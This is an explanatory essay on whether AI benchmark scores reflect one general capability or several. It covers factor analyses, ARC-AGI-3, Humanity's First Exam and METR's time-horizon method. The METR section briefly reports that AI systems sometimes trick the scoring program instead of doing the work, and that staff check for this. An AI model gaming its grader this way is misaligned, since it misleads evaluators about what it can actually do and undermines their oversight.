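The general factor rose reliably with model size, but most of the specific factors hardly rose. The instruction-following factor depended on how developers had tuned the model, and the tuning that raised it most was associated with lower scores on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Many leaderboard entries are small variants of one another, and the leaderboard closed in March 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

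### Adding people to the scale

A single scale works tolerably for AI models partly because they resemble each other, but it fails once people are included. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and near chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse. The formula behind the Epoch index can't produce both results, because scores rise with C on every benchmark, so whichever has the higher C, the person or the model, should score higher on both.

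A model from September 2026 replaces the single scale with four. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a positive loading on each ability, a difficulty d, and a floor c for the score that guessing would earn:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of domain experts. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

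| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above the average person, below a domain expert | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027, past the top performers by mid-2028 |
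| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody had tested recent models | None |

Every AI model since 2023 scores above all the human tiers on scientific knowledge, so the dates at which AI passes the best people on scientific knowledge and on fluid intelligence are about five years apart. That is a wide gap for anyone who expects abilities to arrive together. However, the science benchmarks mostly reward breadth of recall, a strength of AI models, so outscoring people on them does not mean that AI is better at doing science.

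The four-ability version predicts scores much better than a single scale does. In a leave-one-out test, which hides one score at a time and predicts it from the others, its predictive fit was better by about 1,000 points, with a margin of error of 33. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the human test-takers, whose scores don't fit a single scale, so the result doesn't show that AI models alone need four dimensions.

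The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, the fitting procedure produced one set of abilities in some runs and a different set in the others. To get a stable answer, the researchers required higher human tiers to be at least as good as lower ones at everything, so that an expert is never worse than a generalist. They also favored fits in which each new release in a family of AI models was better than the one before. These assumptions account for about 107 of the 1,000 points of improvement, and with them all ten runs produced the same four abilities. Fitting three abilities under the same assumptions still gave inconsistent results.

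Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best AI models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier on agentic capabilities. The 95% intervals on the dates extend several years beyond the central estimates. Where a recent model has few scores for an ability, part of its apparent progress on that ability comes from the assumption that new releases improve.

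The formula adds the four abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A research project, however, may need all four at once. The researchers tried a version of the formula in which every ability is necessary, but the fit did not converge.

### Earlier studies

Factor analyses of language models began with much weaker systems than today's. Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks and 29 models from 2020 to early 2023, mostly versions of GPT-3 and its contemporaries. They concluded that capability was "not monolithic" and reported that three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), together accounted for 82% of the variance. They acknowledged that the fit was poor by the usual standards, but a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples gave similar results.

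The three factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A general factor placed above the three would reproduce those correlations exactly and would be almost identical to the comprehension factor. The same results can therefore be described either as three correlated abilities or as one general ability with some specialisation.

Later in 2023, David Ilić reported that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in performance on two leaderboards. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) repeated the analysis more carefully. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, and chose 12 tests to represent four kinds of human ability. They found a general factor and a smaller one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. The general factor explained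 about 66% of the variance by Krakauer's account, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) aimed to forecast scores. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. None of the models had been tuned to follow instructions. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Using only the components and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, and programming ability contributed most to that prediction. A few dimensions measured on simple tests can therefore predict performance on more complex tasks, at least when those tasks draw on skills that the simple tests cover.

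### Why the number of factors varies

The studies disagree about whether there are one, two, three or four dimensions, and most of the disagreement comes from choices the analysts made.

The choice of models matters because a factor can only reflect differences among the systems in the sample. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, or from 2019 to 2025, whatever separates the extremes will dominate the results. Across 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kearns found a mean correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

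The choice of tasks limits which factors can appear. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their tasks measured next-word prediction directly. Later studies used few or no such tasks, so they could not have found it. Analysts can also choose the dimensions in advance. *Beyond Scores* (2026) divides mathematics into 35 abilities, chemistry into 58 and computer science into 12, and scores 41 models on the mathematical ones. The resulting ability profiles predict the models' answers to unseen questions well, so they are useful, but the 35 mathematical abilities came from a theory of mathematical skill rather than from the data.

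Researchers must also choose how to handle missing scores. Krakauer dropped every model that lacked a score on any of the five benchmarks, which left 19 out of 39. Burnham kept incomplete models and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. That keeps more data, but it tends to make models look more alike than they may be, and can hide an unusual strength that nobody tested.

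Even the units of the scores can affect how many factors appear. When Kearns analysed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then reanalysed the same models' answers, allowing for guessing and stretching the scale near its ends so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

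The last and least obvious choice is the rotation, which is how the axes are drawn. A factor analysis finds how many dimensions are needed to describe the data, but there are infinitely many ways to draw axes through those dimensions. Suppose that some tests measure mathematics and others measure coding, with correlations equal to Epoch's medians of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. The two sets of loadings below both fit these correlations.

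| Test | General factor | Contrast factor | Mathematical ability | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mathematics test | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Any coding test | 0.86 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their correlation. With the general and contrast factors, a mathematics test and a coding test correlate at 0.86 × 0.86 − 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.68. With the two separate abilities, the correlation is 0.77 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.77, which is also about 0.68. The general factor accounts for 93% of the shared variance in the first description, while each ability accounts for half in the second.

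Correlations cannot distinguish between these two descriptions. The first component in a principal component analysis is always something like the general factor, because it is the direction with the most variance. Many rotation methods favor factors that each affect only some of the tests, so they tend to produce separate abilities. A result such as "one factor explains 75%" therefore depends partly on the AI models and partly on the analyst's choice of axes.

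The positive correlation holds under all these choices. In every one of these datasets, models that are better at one kind of test are, on average, better at most others.

### Research skills that the benchmarks leave out

These benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions, mathematics problems, puzzles and programming tasks. Hardly any involve choosing a research question or judging someone else's idea. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that it is far from covering the full range of useful work. Epoch AI also had difficulty finding long-running measures of progress outside programming and mathematics. The agentic benchmarks come closest to research, but mostly to its engineering side, since they give the model a goal to reach.

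The omission is partly a result of the method. The Epoch index needs scores between 0 and 1, so it excludes benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, where people compare two outputs and pick the better one. Expert comparison is an obvious way to assess research proposals, which have no answer key and may take months to test by experiment.

A factor analysis can't estimate a loading for a skill that nobody has tested. Research judgement might have a loading of 0.9 or 0.3 on the general factor, and the correlations among existing benchmarks would be the same in both cases. To estimate the loading, researchers would have to give a few dozen AI models the same research decisions to make, then wait to learn which models had chosen well.

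## Why benchmark scores rise together

Nobody has measured how strongly research judgement depends on the general factor, so any forecast of AI systems' research judgement relies on an assumption about why the factor exists. If Burnham's "deep" explanation is right, AI systems will become good at choosing research directions even if no developer works on it, whereas under his "contingent" explanation they will stay bad at it until someone pays to train them for it.

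Benchmark scores can rise together whether or not models have a general ability, because differences in developers' spending can produce the same pattern. A developer with more money buys more mathematics problems, coding exercises and science questions for training than its rivals do, and it buys more again the next year. Its models then beat both its rivals' models and its own older ones on all three kinds of test. A factor analysis of these scores would find a single factor with positive loadings, but that factor would measure spending.

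Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, leans slightly towards the contingent view. One piece of evidence is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. Burnham gives more weight to how much developers spend on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if raising one general ability had the same effect. But this isn't conclusive either, because training on this material might also improve performance everywhere else.

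### Release date and model size

Later AI models are better at nearly everything, and that alone makes scores correlate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models.

If two benchmarks were related only because scores on both improve with time, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with release date. In Krakauer's data, a linear time trend accounts for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Their correlations with date are 0.69 and 0.85, so the trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.58 between them. After removing the trend, Krakauer still found a correlation of 0.47, the lowest of any pair. Release date therefore explains much of the general factor but not all of it.

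Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar check on newer models, using the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard from July 2026 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before Zhu adjusted for release date and 59.6% after. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large. The standard test for the number of factors supported only one, both before and after the adjustment.

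Zhu also tried to predict each professional benchmark from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three-factor advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so there may be some structure beyond a single index, but not much.

Adjusting for date can also remove what a forecaster wants to measure. If a single underlying ability exists and developers raise it every year, it will closely track the date, so subtracting the time trend will remove most of it. Zhu acknowledges that the part linked to date contains real improvement. The adjusted figures show how far models of the same age differ along one dimension, but not whether that dimension reflects ability or budget.

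Comparing only models from the same period avoids the adjustment. Krakauer's same-period groups have eight models at most, too few to establish that the general factor is weakening, but they suggest one way a common factor can appear and disappear. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.92 even after Krakauer removed the first component. Among models from the next six months, the equivalent correlation was only 0.13. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all focused on making models bigger, and then began to specialise.

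Krakauer also takes the negative correlations left after removing the first component as a sign of hidden specialisation. Across all 19 models, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on that component. Removing such a component brings the average to about −0.25 whatever the models are like, so the negative correlations alone are not evidence of a trade-off between skills.

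Model size can create correlations in the same way as release date. A model with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tends to do better on most tests. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) found that size and release date had the strongest correlations with benchmark scores. It links the effect of date partly to the amount of training text, which grew from 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) for the first LLaMA model to roughly 15 trillion for the newest models it covers.

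Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is an illusion, a proxy for model size. In Kearns's data, the dominant factor did rise with model size. When Kearns rescaled the scores and treated size as a separate cause of the models' abilities, three factors with more even shares replaced it. But rescaling alone was enough to produce this change, and adding size barely altered the three factors' shares.

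Model size contributes to the general factor, but the study doesn't show that size creates it. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each task, the largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

Kearns's three factors all rise with model size, which makes the skills they cover correlate. But each factor starts to rise at a larger size than the one before, so the skills appear in sequence as models grow. The first factor covers counting and simple parsing, and the second covers multi-step reasoning and recognizing sarcasm. The third, found mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of a situation through many changes.

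The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by their demands on 18 predefined abilities, point out that factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. If all current models were equally poor at choosing research directions, no factor for that ability would appear, even after adjusting for date or size.

### Two theories of human intelligence without a single cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations among human test scores don't need a common cause. Thomson imagined a mind made up of a great many small, independent elements, with each test drawing on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because they share some elements. If one test draws on a random fraction p of the elements and another on a fraction q, and all elements count equally, the expected correlation is

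√p × √q

Two tests that use 64% and 49% of the elements would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give the same correlation, so a factor analysis would find a general factor even if the mind had no general ability.

In an AI system, the elements might be facts, procedures and habits of reasoning learned during training. Performance on a new research task would then depend on how many of the task's elements the system had already learned from other work. Most of research might therefore require little new learning. But if choosing a research direction takes even one essential element that no other task exercises, a high general factor would not help with it.

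Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their theory, abilities are independent at first but help one another grow, as when a child who reads well gets more out of a mathematics textbook. In a simple version with two abilities, the levels they settle at are

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the two abilities would reach alone, and m is how strongly each ability helps the other. Even if K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the abilities x₁ and x₂ is 2m / (1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m = 0.3. At that value of m, training that targets the first ability and raises K₁ by one unit raises the first ability by 1.10 units but the second by only 0.33.

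Krakauer adds that scores may rise together because developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks, a cause with no close human parallel. A correlation requires differences between models, so shared text can't produce one if every model has the same amount of it, but differences in how much broad, good-quality text each developer used would.

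| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What happens on a research task nobody has trained |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every task depends on it | AI succeeds once the ability passes the task's threshold |
| Shared elements (Thomson) | Tasks use many of the same elements | AI succeeds if other training has supplied the elements |
| Mutual help (van der Maas) | Progress on one skill speeds progress on others | AI improves, but more slowly than on trained tasks |
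| Parallel investment | Developers pay for many skills at once | AI improves little |

### Training one skill and testing another

Researchers can test the explanations in the table by training a model on one subject and measuring how its scores on other subjects change. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, mostly in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes one such experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The researchers trained it on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, one subject at a time. Whichever subject they chose, the model gained about 20 percentage points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Training on other subjects improved science scores less readily. Logic and puzzle scores each hardly moved unless the model was trained on that particular subject.

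*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables. It attributes this to pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, which had already covered mathematics, code and science well. Reinforcement learning then brought out this knowledge. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose considerably less on the harder benchmarks than on the easy ones.

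The results on mathematics and code conflict. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models with extra training in mathematics improved by 2.2% on mathematics and 4.8% on code, and models with extra training in code improved by 9.5% on code and 15.4% on mathematics. Both groups gained more in the subject they had not been given extra training in, which suggests that something besides transfer affected the gains, perhaps how much room each model had to improve. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. None of the four explanations predicts that a skill will get worse, though a small model may forget some of what it learned earlier.

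The best evidence for broad transfer comes from *REASONING GYM* (2025). After training on games, a model improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on tasks labelled "cognition", although it had done poorly at the games. The researchers suggest that it learned to work within constraints, a skill that all these tasks use. It might also have learned something more basic, such as working in steps and giving its answer in the expected form.

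*Breaking Barriers* found that models with extra training in mathematics, code or both gained 11.1% on mathematics and 5.8% on code, but lost 0.3% on knowledge-heavy tasks. The lack of improvement on knowledge-heavy tasks may be the most relevant result for research judgement, because choosing a research direction also requires a lot of knowledge and has no fixed answer format.

These experiments fit Thomson's account of shared elements better than they fit a single ability or wholly separate ones. Training in one subject improves performance in some others but not all, and it helps most in subjects that pretraining already covered well. But a defender of the deep view could reply that general ability comes from pretraining on varied text, and that brief reinforcement learning in one subject is unlikely to raise it. The published experiments also use models far smaller than the best current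 systems, and transfer could be stronger in larger models.

### ARC-AGI-3

As another test, Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks qualify. Benchmarks where the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which makes AI capabilities look more uneven than they are.

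ARC-AGI-3 comes close to what Burnham had in mind. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games in March 2026, when the best AI systems scored below 1%.

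| Model | Time of result, 2026 | Score on ARC Prize's own setup | Score with reasoning kept between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The spring scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Faisal (2026) gives the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3%.

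The last column shows results when the model keeps its private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. Part of the model's apparent lack of ability was therefore poor memory, which better software could fix. Some apparent gaps in research skill may be as easy to fix.

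GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on games that people learn in minutes. A single-factor account is consistent with this only if the games have a higher threshold for AI than the proof did. It is also consistent with the jump to 62.7% in September if success rises steeply near the threshold. But nobody could have predicted the threshold from how hard people find the games.

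On the contingent account, developers trained for the games. The foundation believes developers had already done this, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model correctly matched numbers to colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the color code. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions a computer verifies, and train on those.

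Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games are hidden, and that the designers tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer could still build thousands of other games without instructions for it to practise on. Outsiders don't know what GPT-6 Astra trained on, so they can't tell how much of the jump in its score came from such practice.

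ARC Prize calls the result a step change and evidence of progress towards generalization. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike open-ended work in the real world. A weakness that looked fundamental in March had largely disappeared by September, and that speed matters for forecasting the automation window whichever account is right.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for weaknesses using easier questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models.

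That percentage partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of them include an image. Even so, it means that models got questions with images wrong at least about twice as often as the others. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the exam exaggerates how often AI fails at simple tasks. But the weakness in vision also appears without that filter. *HumanSightBench* (2026) selected visual questions that people can solve, and the best of the eight models it tested got 65.6% right within three attempts.

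Vision seems to depend on something that reasoning doesn't supply. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could reason, the share of mathematical question groups it answered correctly on all 16 attempts fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the share for visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

Yet models that are better at the mathematical questions are usually better at the visual ones too. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between mathematical and visual scores is about 0.90. Release date can't explain much of this, because the models all came out within about four months. Size does contribute, since some of the models are small, fast versions. Among the 12 best models overall, the correlation is 0.68, although picking models by overall score tends to lower it.

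The weaker skill can also catch up quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of question groups answered correctly every time rose from 71% to 83% in mathematics and from 31% to 62% in vision. This would happen if a general ability had risen and vision had more room to improve, or if Anthropic had worked on vision in particular.

Across the exam's 19 categories of question, human accuracy and AI accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The researchers wrote all of these questions to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for ordinary tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that the research tasks people find hardest will be automated last.

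### Skills without a usable training signal

Even if the contingent view is right, a developer could keep the automation window short by training every research skill at once. Burnham sees no limit in principle to this "everything at once" strategy, given enough training data and computing power, but the improvement lasts only while investors keep paying for it.

The developer would also need a way to train each skill. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Debugging meets both conditions. Papers and textbooks supply plenty of knowledge for choosing research directions, but checking a choice can take months.

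Grading research directions takes far more compute than grading code. Suppose that a skill takes 100,000 graded attempts to learn. If each attempt is a piece of code that one machine can run and test in ten minutes, 1,000 machines can grade all the attempts in 17 hours. If each attempt is a research direction that takes 100 machines three months to try out, grading them all takes 2.5 million machine-years.

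Developers can look for training signals that are easier to collect than the results of real projects. They could have a model predict the results of finished experiments, try ideas out on small models, or ask experienced researchers to rate its proposals. Each of these rewards something slightly different from choosing good projects, because an idea can work on a small model and fail on a large one, and experts can be wrong about which proposals are promising. If the substitutes are good enough, research judgement could improve as fast as coding has. Otherwise it will improve only as fast as real projects produce results, and it could lag for years after AI has taken over the rest of the work.

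## METR's time horizons on software tasks

METR calculates its time horizons from software tasks, which a computer can score quickly and exactly by running the finished program. Choosing a research direction has no such check. If one number per AI system can't describe success on these software tasks, it is unlikely to describe success across all of AI research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

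METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable human time for a task, an expert estimates one.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, currently six. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast the finished code runs, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. Staff also check for attempts in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

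METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log2(H/L)))

This formula is the item response curve, but it uses human completion time instead of an estimated difficulty. P is the probability of success on a task that takes people L hours, H is the system's 50% horizon, and s is the slope. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives a family of n similar tasks the same total weight as √n separate tasks.

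For a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The system's 80% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, is about 24 minutes.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

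### The 2025 results

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, 97 were more varied tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
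| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR tested 12 leading models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

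Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, but o1, a later OpenAI model, did this in only two of 32. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which happened 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. The failures aren't directly comparable because o1's were on harder tasks. Still, they suggest that the weakness limiting the horizon changes from one generation of models to the next, even when the horizon follows a smooth trend.

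### Too few long tasks

The 2025 suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed some of its testing software, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to chance. A new mix of tasks was therefore enough to make the doubling time look about a fifth shorter.

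A model's measured horizon can depend on a small number of tasks. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in that range in *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't show that any single model's horizon is accurate.

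To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and by February 2026 it had few longer ones left. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon had followed the long-run trend of doubling every seven months since o3, a year earlier, it would have been about seven hours. It was therefore growing faster than the trend, but METR could not tell how much faster from those tasks. Kinniment and colleagues based their doubling time of 3.6 months on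 longer tasks that METR has used since.

Cotra also wonders whether the idea of a horizon breaks down for very long tasks. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and most projects that take several person-years are collections of smaller ones. If every large project could be divided this way, AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But it could work for many software projects, in which case the last few doublings before a year-long horizon would matter less than the earlier ones.

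### Horizons at 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The 2025 figures below for later models come from METR's first suite, most of them as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

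| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 10 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessors. This may be a result of how the curve is fitted, although it makes the model look able to do much longer tasks but less consistent. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitted curve has to flatten to allow for those failures, which pushes the two horizons apart. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

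METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the limits of its method that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. A curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails.

METR also compared ways of fitting the curve by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. The predictions were best when every AI system had the same slope, which suggests that the differences in slope are mostly noise and that the true ratio between the two horizons is about the same for all systems. This gives the single-factor view some support, since describing each system with a second number, its own slope, made the predictions worse. But the slope describes only how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR did not test whether adding a second ability, such as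 skill at machine learning as opposed to ordinary programming, would improve the predictions.

Another objection to the 80% horizons comes from Moss (2026), who argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's alternative curves mostly raise the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to a factor of two. Nguyen and Fithian account for the variation in difficulty, but their curves for the strongest systems are nearly the same as simpler ones, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Moss also finds that four different shapes of trend fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts, which is a bigger problem for forecasters.

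### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exact, but the lengths involve a lot of guesswork. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the 2026 suite have times from people who did them. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote one of the tasks complains that METR's data give 18 hours for the task's easy version and 10 hours for its hard one.

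METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Errors in these times tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

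Ignoring failed human attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. In the 2025 data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If one person finishes in four hours and another gives up after ten, METR records four hours, although a typical professional would probably need longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Combined with METR's 30% reduction, that would leave the best models' horizons roughly unchanged. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals, which were already very wide, by only 14%.

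A larger discrepancy comes from who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few of METR's own software issues, which the code's maintainers had already fixed. The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. A 12-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore be only 40 minutes to two and a half hours for someone who knows the code.

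AI researchers working on their own projects are more like the maintainers. Using the researchers' own times to place research tasks on METR's scale will therefore give automation dates that are too early. Familiarity may also save proportionally more time on long projects, where there is more to know. The gap between the first and last tasks to be automated would then be larger than the gap estimated from the researchers' times.

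### How well length predicts difficulty

Even perfectly accurate times would be useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This held on average in the 2025 data, where the average success rate across all models fell steadily as tasks got longer, and task length explained 83% of the variation.

The main exception is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length. Several GPT-4-era models had horizons in this range, so their nearly fourfold differences in horizon exaggerate how much they differed in ability. Similarly, in a reanalysis under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, a reader who used only METR's fully private tasks could hardly tell whether longer tasks were harder among those that took less than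 an hour.

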